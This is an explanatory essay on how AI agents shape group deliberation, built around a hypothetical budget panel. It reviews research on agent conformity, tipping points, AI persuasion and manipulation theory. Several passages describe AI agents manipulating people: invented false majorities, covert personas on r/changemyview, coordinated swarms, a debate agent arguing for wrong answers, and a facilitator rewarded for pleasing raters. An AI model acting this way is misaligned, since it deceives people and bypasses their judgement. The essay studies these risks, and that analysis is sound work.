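Some evidence supports the idea that first opinions last. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) fitted a formula of this type to group discussions and found that both people and language models kept some attachment to their first answers. The language models followed their peers more closely than people did. The formula described people less well than it described language models, so the percentages in the table are better read as illustrations than as forecasts for a real panel.

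### Agents are steadier in the company of other agents

If language models follow their peers, it is partly unrealistic to assume that an agent never changes its opinion. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), a model answered questions alongside six other agents. In one version of the test, Llama3-70B conformed 69.9% of the time when all six shared an opinion and 32.6% of the time when only three did. A lone agent among eight residents who agree with one another might therefore change its opinion before they do.

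*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which models made more harmful changes in response to a wrong consensus than helpful changes in response to a right one. Models also differ in how they respond to pressure. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) reports that agents strongly resist abandoning a "yes" on questions of value and opinion, so whether they keep their position may depend on how someone phrases the question.

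How often models conform also depends slightly on who they are told makes up the majority. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that answered immediately conformed 17.4% of the time to a majority labelled as AI, 13.3% to one with no label and 11.8% to one labelled as human. Only the increase for the AI label was statistically reliable, and the differences nearly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

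Together these findings suggest that an agent's persistence depends partly on how many similar agents are present. A single agent facing a united group of people is under pressure to conform, but when several agents share a view, each has a majority to conform to, so they may hold their position while the people adjust theirs.

### Mixed groups and an abstract shape

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the share of agents in groups of 24. Each group played 40 rounds of a description game:

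1. The software pairs the members at random, with new pairs in every round.
2. Both members of a pair see the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces, and each writes one English sentence describing it.
3. Each member then sees the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences are. A higher score earns more money.

The figure never changed, so a group could gradually settle on one description. The human players came from universities in China and knew that any partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents were in the group. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and were told only to earn as much as possible. Chen and colleagues measured consensus by the average similarity of the members' final sentences, after adjusting for differences in personal style.

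| Agents | People | Consensus | Change from no agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 | +4% |

In the group with three agents, the agents moved further towards the people's initial wording than the people moved towards the agents', although three agents are too few to be sure of this. In the groups with eight or more agents, the people moved further. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree on their own terms, that with more agents neither side adapts enough, and that a large majority of agents restores agreement on the agents' terms.

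The group with three agents settled on final descriptions that used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 settled on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Another language model rated, from 0 to 1, how much each final sentence compared the figure to something real. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. If agents had a similar effect on the budget panel's language, "somewhere for the kids to go after school" might become "a multi-use youth facility", which is harder to picture and perhaps easier to cut from the budget.

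It took fewer agents to influence the group's words than its ideas. With eight agents, their contribution to the final vocabulary was 60.7%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a share of the words, but their formula adjusts for group size, so 50% means that agents and people contributed equally per head. Without the adjustment, the agents would account for roughly 44% of the early uses of those words, which is still high given that they made up a third of the group. On the adjusted scale, their contribution to the final ideas was only about 36%, so they were mostly supplying words for people's ideas. With 18 agents, their contribution to the ideas reached 100%.

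### What gave the agents influence

The agents' first sentences were much more alike than the people's, because the agents shared a model. The agents also changed less. In the first 20 rounds, people adopted more of their partners' wording than agents did, before settling into wording of their own.

To test whether this steadiness mattered, Chen and colleagues changed the agents in groups that had eight agents. The last column of the table shows the agents' contribution to the ideas divided by their contribution to the words, so a higher figure means they influenced the ideas more relative to the words.

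| Agents | Consensus | Ideas relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate their partners | No reliable change | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own wording | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Running on a weaker model | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Persistent agents had more influence on the ideas, as the averaging models suggest. But their group agreed less, whereas in DeGroot's model everyone eventually adopts the opinion of a member who never changes theirs. Each person met an agent in about 14 of the 40 rounds, which should have been enough to bring them much of the way to the agents' opinion. The result fits better with the idea that members keep part of their first opinion or start to ignore a stubborn partner.

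The weaker model was a smaller version of the stronger one, with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. Chen and colleagues say it could not keep its wording consistent from round to round, which left the people freer to converge among themselves. If the budget panel upgrades its agents to a more capable model, they may represent the absent residents better but also influence the other participants more, even though the number of agents stays the same.

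### Following a description without liking it

After the game, people in the group with 18 agents agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. They were also more inclined to say that AI had led the group to it, but that difference was less certain.

Chen and colleagues then showed each person some of the sentences that earlier partners had written. People were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it. They were more willing to adopt a sentence if it was close to the group's average. In the group with 18 agents, however, people were more willing to adopt sentences they attributed to AI. Chen and colleagues interpret this reversal as conformity overcoming resistance to AI.

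The payment is a simpler explanation. In that group, 18 of a person's 23 possible partners were agents, and matching a partner's sentence earned money, so even someone who hated the word "asymmetrical" had a good reason to write it. Residents on the panel earn nothing by repeating an agent's phrase, so this pressure should be weaker there. They could still write things they don't endorse if they are tired and want the meeting to end.

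### One group of each kind

Chen and colleagues used one family of models and a single abstract figure. Players gave no reasons and had nothing at stake in the description except the payment, so the game is much better evidence of how a group settles on wording than of how it decides what to fund.

A bigger problem is the small number of groups. The five conditions had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people, exactly enough for one group each. The test comparing the final sentences treated about 120 sentences from each group as separate observations, although their writers had spent 40 rounds imitating one another. The test can show that two particular groups ended up with different descriptions, but not that agents caused the difference. If someone in the group with eight agents had written "rabbit" in the first round, that group might have agreed easily. The rise, fall and recovery of consensus is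 therefore a good hypothesis but not yet an established pattern.

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that polarisation differed between networks of people, networks of agents and a network of both. The researchers arranged 25 positions in a grid and passed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease between neighbouring positions for eight rounds. In each round, participants chose the neighbouring statement that the group would most likely accept, then revised it. The researchers coded the statements as for, against or neutral, and used the variance to measure polarisation. Final polarisation was 0.45 in the network of people, 0.20 in the network that was half people and half agents, and 0.36 on average in the networks of agents.

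This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' result, because a half-and-half group agreed most in one experiment and less than people alone in the other. But Gaubert and colleagues also ran their human and mixed networks only once each. They ran the agent network 21 times, and the 95% interval for its average, 0.22 to 0.49, implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 between runs. If networks with people vary about as much, the difference between 0.45 and 0.20 could easily be due to chance.

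Instructions also affect how polarised agent networks become. When Gaubert and colleagues told the agents to express their own opinions rather than opinions the group would accept, polarisation ended at 0.57.

It would be feasible to replicate the description game with about 24 groups, which would show whether consensus really dips when a third of the members are agents. For *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), researchers ran that many mixed groups of 20 in a road-choice game over four days. Eight groups had 5 agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15.

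### One agent or several

In the averaging models, three agents with the same opinion have three times the weight of one. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond this way. They had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. Every participant saw the same arguments, which the agents took turns presenting when there were several. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other.

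When agents disagreed with people, those facing three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those facing one moved 0.16 points away from it. The share of people who said they felt pressure to agree rose from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. One person facing five agents described the experience as "kinda like mean girls but with AI". However, five agents did not produce a reliably larger shift in people's views than one or three.

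Five agents did not move participants further, and Song and colleagues suggest this was because they put enough pressure on participants to provoke resistance. The participants facing five agents were about seven years younger on average than the others, but this is unlikely to explain the result because younger people tended to be more susceptible in this study.

People felt more social pressure when there were more agents, but did not rate the agents' opinions as more informative. That rating was sensible, because a second copy of a model that repeats the first adds no evidence. People still changed their opinions, which suggests that knowing the agents are copies doesn't fully protect people from being swayed by how many there are.

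It is uncertain how far adding agents increases their influence. *The More, The Stronger?* (2025) found that five agents shifted people's opinions of two paintings significantly more than one agent did. For the budget panel, the safest reading is that three agents can have more influence than one, but probably not three times as much.

### Unanimous agents, dissenters and gradual converts

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) followed 127 people through four exchanges with three agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed. A third began like the second, but one supportive agent changed sides in the third exchange and the other in the fourth.

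On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and most when everyone else opposed them, and slowest and least when they had only one opponent. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. This is mildly reassuring for the panel, whose members mostly disagree about what they want, but estimates of costs and accident rates may be more vulnerable to unanimous opposition.

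The comparison does not isolate the effect of dissent, because the unanimous groups also had three opponents instead of one. A better test would compare three opponents alone with three opponents plus one ally. Some participants responded by holding their original view more strongly, particularly when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted.

People who watched agents change sides one by one became more confident than people who faced a single opponent throughout. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like growing evidence even when nobody has added any. Some participants, however, found the unexplained changes suspicious.

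Suppose the panel's three representative agents run on the same model, and their positions drift towards supporting the crossing in March, May and June. To the residents, it may look as if the case for the crossing is winning people over. A record like Belief Engine's, which ties each change of position to a claim, would help them tell whether the agents were responding to arguments or sharing a tendency of the model.

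### Tipping points

In the averaging models, a small weight produces a small shift at each meeting. Some group choices instead stay fixed until a minority reaches a certain size. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, showed this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Randomly paired members tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, earning money if they matched and losing money if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, Centola and colleagues added confederates who always used a different one.

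In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others were using it at the end. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name took over only in the group with the additional one.

The jump occurs because members choose between names and cannot settle on something in between. If a tenth of your partners use the new name, you still earn more by keeping the old one. Once enough of them use the new name, you earn more by switching, and each person who switches makes switching worthwhile for someone else.

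Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold. In their model, it rises when people remember more past interactions, but stays well below half. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* simulates groups committed to each side. If the group committed to the existing view is large enough, its rivals win supporters gradually and never reach a tipping point. On the panel, a few residents who consistently defended their own priorities could have the same effect.

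Populations of language models have much less predictable thresholds. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of agents, usually 24, play a similar naming game. Each agent saw its last few interactions and tried to choose the same name as a random partner. The groups settled on a shared name without central instruction, within about 15 rounds for most models. The researchers then added committed agents, which always used an alternative name. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the shared name ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group already used. One population abandoned its name without any committed agents.

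The cause was a preference that came more from the agents' interactions than from the individual agents. Agents with no memory picked each of the two names about equally often. After a couple of interactions, however, their choices began to favour one name, because the model responded differently to histories that were identical except that the names were swapped. Repeated matches then strengthened this preference. Testing one agent at a time can miss such a bias, as in the conversations that NERDS described.

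Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured these thresholds for every pair of names in a set. In one population, a committed 3% could switch the group from one name to another, but switching it back took more than 63%. Some changes were easier to make through a third name, which was easy to reach from the first and easy to leave for the second. These shortcuts made up less than 10% of two-step routes when the committed agents needed at each step were added together. Because such shortcuts exist, a convention's resistance to one alternative is a poor guide to its stability, which would matter most if someone coordinated the agents on purpose.

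Three of the budget panel's nine participants are agents, which is above the 25% tipping point in Centola and colleagues' experiment, but that doesn't mean the agents are about to sway the panel. The confederates in the experiment all promoted one name and never wavered, while the three agents represent people with different wishes. They would act as a committed minority only where their principals agree, or where they have so little record of their principals' views that they repeat the model prior. In a group of nine, one person's mood can also matter more than any threshold that holds for large populations.

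The pattern of change also depends on the kind of decision. An amount of money can move by a few hundred pounds at a time, so the panel should check for slow drift by comparing each year's allocation with what the residents wanted before they heard from any agent. A choice of category, such as whether the youth club counts as "safety" or "leisure", is more like a name, and could stay the same for months and then change within a meeting or two. Any limit on the share of agents would have to account for both patterns.

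## Manipulation, and how it differs from persuasion

An agent that asks for the youth club every month does so openly, and residents who are tired of the request can say so. Manipulation, by contrast, gets round a person's judgement, typically because it is hidden or exploits a weakness. Rational persuasion offers reasons that the person can examine and reject. Coercion is usually open too, but it removes options until only one is worth choosing.

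Philosophers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Four invented incidents on the budget panel show what the disagreement is about:

- Selective summary: everything in the facilitator's April summary is true, but it leaves out a builder's offer to repair the club's roof at half price.
- Flattery: an agent tells a resident that she has the best head for figures on the panel, then asks her to support the crossing.
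- False majority: an agent writes that most members already support the crossing, when only four of the nine do.
- Frightened child: an agent describes one of the children whom cars hit last winter, who is still afraid to walk to school.

### Hidden influence, bypassed reason and faulty attitudes

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting that person's decision-making vulnerabilities. The influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what affected their choice. These vulnerabilities include common biases, such as the tendency to go along with what others have decided.

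Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this definition is hard to make precise. Taken literally, it covers hypnosis and subliminal messages, but almost nothing that people do to each other in meetings. If it is broadened to include every non-rational influence, it also covers graphic warnings about texting while driving, which few people would call manipulative.

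The same entry describes the philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 proposal that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Bypassed reason | Faulty attitudes |
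|---|---|---|---|
| Selective summary | Yes, if deliberate and hard to detect | No, residents reason from what they have | Yes, if meant to mislead |
| Flattery | Only if she doesn't notice it | Only on the loose reading | Yes, if the praise is exaggerated |
| False majority | Yes | Not on the literal reading | Yes |
| Frightened child | No, the appeal is open | Only on the loose reading | No, if the fear fits the danger |

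The example of the frightened child shows that emotion does not distinguish manipulation from persuasion. Cars have hit two children at the junction, so residents have good reason to be afraid of it. On Noggle's account, the appeal would become manipulative if the agent tried to make them more afraid than the danger warrants.

The false majority is a problem for the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. A resident who believes the claim may conclude that her vote can't change the result and that she might as well support the crossing. Her reasoning is sound but starts from a false premise. For Susser and colleagues, the claim might be manipulative even if it were true. If seven members supported the crossing and an agent mentioned this only to make the other two conform, it would exploit the same weakness, provided those two did not notice the tactic.

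Every summary leaves something out, so omission alone can't make one manipulative. If the facilitator links to the full transcript, residents can easily find the builder's offer, and the summary's influence may no longer count as hidden. But the summary could still draw their attention away from something important, which is what matters to Noggle.

Open pressure is harder for both accounts to explain. Suppose an agent keeps reopening the question of the crossing until a tired resident votes for it just so she can go home. She has no false beliefs and knows exactly what the agent is doing. According to the Encyclopedia, Noggle's 2025 book treats this as another kind of mistake, because she acts against her own better judgement. That seems right for the tired resident, but someone who gives in to keep the peace with her neighbours may have made no mistake.

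Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is the loss of autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues in response that a victim of manipulation can remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence. Calling an agent manipulative therefore does not establish how much harm it has done.

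### Can an agent without intentions manipulate?

Perhaps nobody told the facilitator to leave out the builder's offer. Google DeepMind's facilitators shifted how groups divided money between charities although their instructions were only to help the groups agree. The argument that such a system cannot manipulate anyone goes like this:

1. To manipulate someone is to influence her intentionally.
2. To intend an influence is to have an aim and to choose the influence as a means to it.
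3. A language model has no aims, and only produces text that its training made likely.
4. Therefore an AI agent cannot manipulate anyone, although people can use it to do so.

Susser and colleagues build the first premise into their definition, and so does Noggle. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer. But the premise may be too strong even when the manipulator is a person. The Encyclopedia reports the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only aim to get her way and be reckless about how she does it. The philosopher Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan may be manipulating them without consciously meaning to.

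Michael Klenk, who also writes on the ethics of technology, goes further and thinks that manipulators disregard whether their method shows the other person any reasons to do what the manipulator wants. This account fits software well, because a company can train an AI facilitator to produce agreement without checking how it does so, and the carelessness might then be the company's.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) challenges the rest of the argument by defining intent without reference to a mind. By this definition, a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the result of planning towards some objective. One way to look for intent is to change what an action achieves and see whether the system adapts. Suppose the facilitator praises residents, and the praise raises the ratings they give its summaries. If researchers remove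 this effect and the facilitator then stops praising people, the praise was probably a means of getting good ratings.

Carroll and colleagues also consider incentives, which depend on how developers train a system. An incentive for some behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the system's reward in training. If a company trains the facilitator on residents' ratings, the path to its reward is

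$$\text{summary}\;\rightarrow\;\text{residents' beliefs and feelings}\;\rightarrow\;\text{rating}$$

The facilitator can earn better ratings by writing better summaries or by making residents easier to please. Ratings depend on residents' beliefs and feelings, so training can reward the facilitator for changing these. Rewarding it for a whole year's ratings would create more opportunities for this, since some changes in people take many meetings.

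An incentive to change people's beliefs does not prove manipulation. The system may never learn to act on it, and people may want the change, as students do when they use a tutoring program. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A definition without intent would count a single accident during training as manipulation, but there is no agreed way to measure intent in a machine. Harm is also hard to measure because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For the panel, the comparison could be with no facilitator, a human facilitator or a different model.

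The original argument is most convincing about blame. Blaming software makes little sense, and a company should not escape responsibility by saying that its product acted on its own. But the residents also need to know whether they can rely on the minutes. If the summary steers them away from a relevant fact in a way they can't detect, it bypasses their judgement, whether or not anyone meant it to. Asking about effects is therefore the better way to find the problem. The panel can ask about intentions later, when it decides whom to hold responsible.

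### What AI can do in one conversation

The most demanding test of AI persuasion so far used one-to-one conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

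Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI models to persuade by providing information. They gave the stronger human persuaders time to prepare and cash prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved people compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
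| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Of the participants who had opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

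In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

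Whether this influence was persuasion or manipulation depends on why more claims work better. Each claim might strengthen the case a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Either would be rational persuasion if the claims were true. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without evaluating any of them, which comes close to bypassing their judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations.

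In the study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants had little ability to tell when their partner was making things up. An agent could therefore mislead people in an open conversation by making more claims than anyone can check.

### How much is left after ten months

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments rated the same positions. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI's remaining effect is probably real but small (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3 points). In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and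 a half months later.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, but it covers a longer period than the one- and two-month follow-ups in earlier research on AI conversations. The follow-up doesn't show when the effect faded. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month and reached 14% of its original size after ten months, about 55% would remain after three. Most of the effect could also have disappeared within days.

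For the budget panel, this difference matters less than the date of the vote. If an agent persuades a resident in February and the panel pays for the crossing in March, the crossing will still be there after her opinion has changed back. An agent on the panel could also talk to her every month. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations sustain an effect, strengthen it or make people more resistant.

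### When other people can answer back

Each participant in these experiments faced a persuader alone. If an agent tells a whole panel that the crossing will halve accidents, a resident who has read the council's report can say that the figure comes from a different kind of road, and everyone else hears both claims. A group also has limited time, and if the panel holds its agents to the length and pace of human speakers, the agents lose what seems to be their main advantage.

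The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's lead may not extend to people whom the listener already knows and trusts. Neighbours on the panel have that trust. But a group can also increase an agent's influence, because a resident whom the agent has persuaded may repeat its argument to people who would have ignored the agent, and because members may conform when several agents agree. The one-to-one results therefore don't show whether the effect on a group would be larger or smaller.

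Language models can be misled in a debate even when they can answer back. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) placed one adversarial agent in debates among models. The agent argued confidently for wrong answers, which reduced the group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds of debate did not reliably help. Letting models look up information could make the problem worse, because it made flawed arguments look more credible.

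The questions had right answers, and no humans took part. The result is most relevant to parts of the panel's work that residents might leave to the agents, such as estimating the cost of the roof. All three representative agents could accept the same bad estimate, so residents can infer little from their agreement about whether an estimate is correct.

### Coordinated agents and invented majorities

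A single agent can misstate what most people think, but many coordinated agents can make the false claim look true. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues warn that groups of AI agents could enter online communities under false identities and create the appearance of a consensus. This would exploit the usually sensible habit of treating agreement among many people as evidence. That habit relies on the opinions being independent, and those of a hundred accounts under one person's control are not.

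Such influence might vary by topic. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 people based on the histories of Reddit users and added 80 AI agents that argued against the majority view. The share of simulated people who ended up on the agents' side was 33.2 percentage points higher than in simulations without the agents when the topic was capitalism, 12.5 points higher when it was abortion and only 0.5 points higher when it was feminism. In further runs on abortion, some of the shift could persist after the agents were removed.

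He and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of the existing consensus, but their figures don't clearly support this. Without the AI agents, 89% of the simulated people ended up in favour of capitalism and 80% in favour of feminism, so the larger majority moved more. Language models played all the people, so the differences may also reflect how the models respond to each topic. The simulation shows that coordinated influence is possible in principle, but its percentages are not forecasts for human communities.

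University of Zurich researchers secretly experimented on real people in the forum r/changemyview. For months, their AI accounts argued with users, and some claimed personal histories, such as being a trauma counsellor or a survivor of sexual assault. The researchers' draft reported that the accounts changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters did. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish the draft, so this result remains an unpublished claim.

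The forum exists for persuasion, so the attempt to persuade was open, but the identities behind it were hidden. Someone who says she has counselled abuse victims is offering her experience as evidence, and if she does not exist, the evidence is false. The invented histories are therefore manipulative on both the hidden-influence and faulty-attitude accounts.

It is less clear whether concealing that an AI wrote the argument would be manipulative by itself. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so the secrecy may not be what changes people's minds. The secrecy can still wrong people, because they never agreed to argue with a machine. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did not know who their partner was either, but they had agreed to take part in a study.

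The budget panel is fairly safe from invented members because the residents know each other, but its public comments page is more exposed. Forty messages in favour of the crossing could come from forty neighbours or from one builder. If one builder wrote them all, a facilitator that reported "strong public support" would unknowingly give a false impression.

### Judging influence by comparison with deliberation

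*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to assess AI influence without deciding which opinions are correct. It compares how opinions change during conversations with an AI with how they change during James Fishkin's deliberative polls. If conversations with an AI move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll on the same question, that is some evidence that the influence is legitimate.

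The study used 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models, either about a set of these proposals or, in the control group, about travel. The models were set up as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade.

Across the proposals, average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. The association was statistically significant for the questions about American policy and for those about chatbots, and the control group showed no sign of it. The six models had similar effects, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

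On the American policy questions, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, but did not detectably change after conversations with AI. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. If so, such flattery could leave a group further apart than a discussion among its members would.

The standard depends on the assumption that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of good influences, such as information, reflection and discussion. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt state this assumption openly in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* But organisers still have to choose the briefing material, and confident speakers can dominate. Deliberative polls are probably better than most of the alternatives, but a model that matched one perfectly would also reproduce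 its faults.

The incidents on the budget panel reveal a more serious difficulty. The direction in which opinion moves cannot by itself distinguish manipulation from persuasion, because both can move people toward either answer. Suppose a deliberative poll would have increased support for the crossing. The false majority pushes residents the same way, so it passes the test. If an agent instead tells residents about a new bypass that will take most of the traffic away from the junction, a relevant fact that the poll's participants never had, support for the crossing falls and the agent fails the test.

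Kroner Dale and colleagues recognise that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments, so they do not want developers to train models to match the polls. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and fairness, and they treat a mismatch with the polls as a reason to investigate. This makes DeliberationBench useful as a warning about a widely used model. It is less useful for a single group, because nobody has held a deliberative poll about this junction, and an average over 65 proposals could hide manipulation on one of them.

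The panel could instead test the influence directly by telling residents how it worked and asking them again. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar idea of asking people, after they have been changed, whether they approve of the change. A resident might change her vote if she learns that only four members supported the crossing, or that a builder had offered to repair the roof at half price. She would probably not change it on learning that the agent told her about the frightened child to make her care about the junction, because she already knew that. The test can miss manipulation because people often defend choices they have made, so it would work best before the vote, when residents can still change their minds freely.

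## Undue influence: how much is too much

Suppose the shift worker's agent never hides anything or manipulates anyone. It answers every objection to the youth club within seconds, and by summer the club gets money at almost every meeting. The other residents may still complain that one absent neighbour now decides more than they do. Influence is undue when it exceeds what a participant's role, reasons or number of principals can justify. To judge the complaint, the panel has to measure the agent's effect and compare it with a standard.

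### The difference between two decisions

An agent's influence is the difference between what the group decides with the agent and what it would have decided without it:

$$I=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid\text{with the agent}\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid\text{without the agent}\,]$$

Y is the decision, such as the club's share of the budget. The formula uses averages because the same people might decide differently on another evening. If the club gets 30% on average with the agent and 22% without it, the agent's influence is 8 percentage points, regardless of how often it spoke.

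"Without the agent" can mean that the shift worker's seat stays empty or that she attends herself. If she would have won 30% for the club, as her agent did, the agent moved the decision by 8 points compared with an empty seat but made no difference compared with her attending. For an agent that represents someone, the comparison with that person attending is usually more informative. An agent that won 40% would have 10 points more influence than she would have had herself. For an agent that facilitates, the natural comparison is with a human facilitator.

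Removing agents one at a time can hide their combined influence. Suppose the crossing passes by 6 votes to 3, with all three representative agents in favour, and the agents have not changed anyone else's vote. If only one agent is removed, the crossing still passes by 5 to 3, so each agent seems to have had no influence. If all three are removed, the vote is a 3–3 tie and the crossing fails. Agents that run on the same model therefore need to be tested together as well as separately.

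Nobody can hold the March meeting again without the agent. Researchers can only compare many similar groups, giving an agent to some of them at random, or simulate groups and run them repeatedly. Both methods give only an estimate of how much an agent influenced any single panel.

### Equality, good reasons and consent

One standard is that each person represented should have equal influence. The shift worker's agent should move decisions about as much as one resident does, and an agent that speaks for three people may move them three times as much. This standard fails when one participant knows something important. The shift worker's agent might be the only one to report that the junction is unlit at five in the morning. If that report convinces everyone to pay for lights, the agent has settled the matter, and limiting it to a ninth of the influence would mean ignoring a fact that the whole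 panel found convincing.

Another standard allows influence in proportion to the quality of a participant's reasons, which is close to what Habermas wanted from deliberation. It works well for the unlit junction but less well when residents simply want different things. Suppose the shift worker wants the club open late for her son, and a neighbour wants benches along his daily walk. Both have decent reasons. If the neighbour pays for an agent with a stronger model and it finds cleverer arguments, the benches should win by this standard. Yet the main difference between the two residents is what they could afford. Someone also has to judge the arguments, and gains influence by doing so.

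The group could instead decide for itself how much influence to accept. Slater (2025) argues in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that a society's autonomy depends on its authorising certain decisions, and that an argument for handing decisions to advanced AI can overlook this. By this standard, the facilitator may choose between two equally popular projects if the panel has knowingly voted to let it. But suppose the facilitator is known to favour road projects, and the six residents who live on the main road outvote the other three to let it choose. The three still have a fair complaint, even though the group knew about the bias when it voted.

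The standards work better together. Equal influence is a sensible starting point for representative agents because the panel can check it with numbers. Reasons that others can examine may justify unequal influence. Consent matters most for a facilitator, which represents nobody, but a group can only consent to influence it has noticed.

### Influence that feels like agreement

*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how 18 pairs of people dealt with an AI agent that joined their video calls by voice. The agent, "Lisa", had its own views and was designed to persuade subtly. Every pair tried three arrangements. In one, Lisa sat at the virtual table and could speak at any time. In another, it waited at the edge until someone invited it in, and in the third, it stayed in private rooms where each person could consult it alone.

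In discussions, people openly disagreed with Lisa and talked about its biases. But they also treated it with the courtesy they would show a colleague. They often asked for its opinion after they had agreed among themselves, which gave it another chance to push its view.

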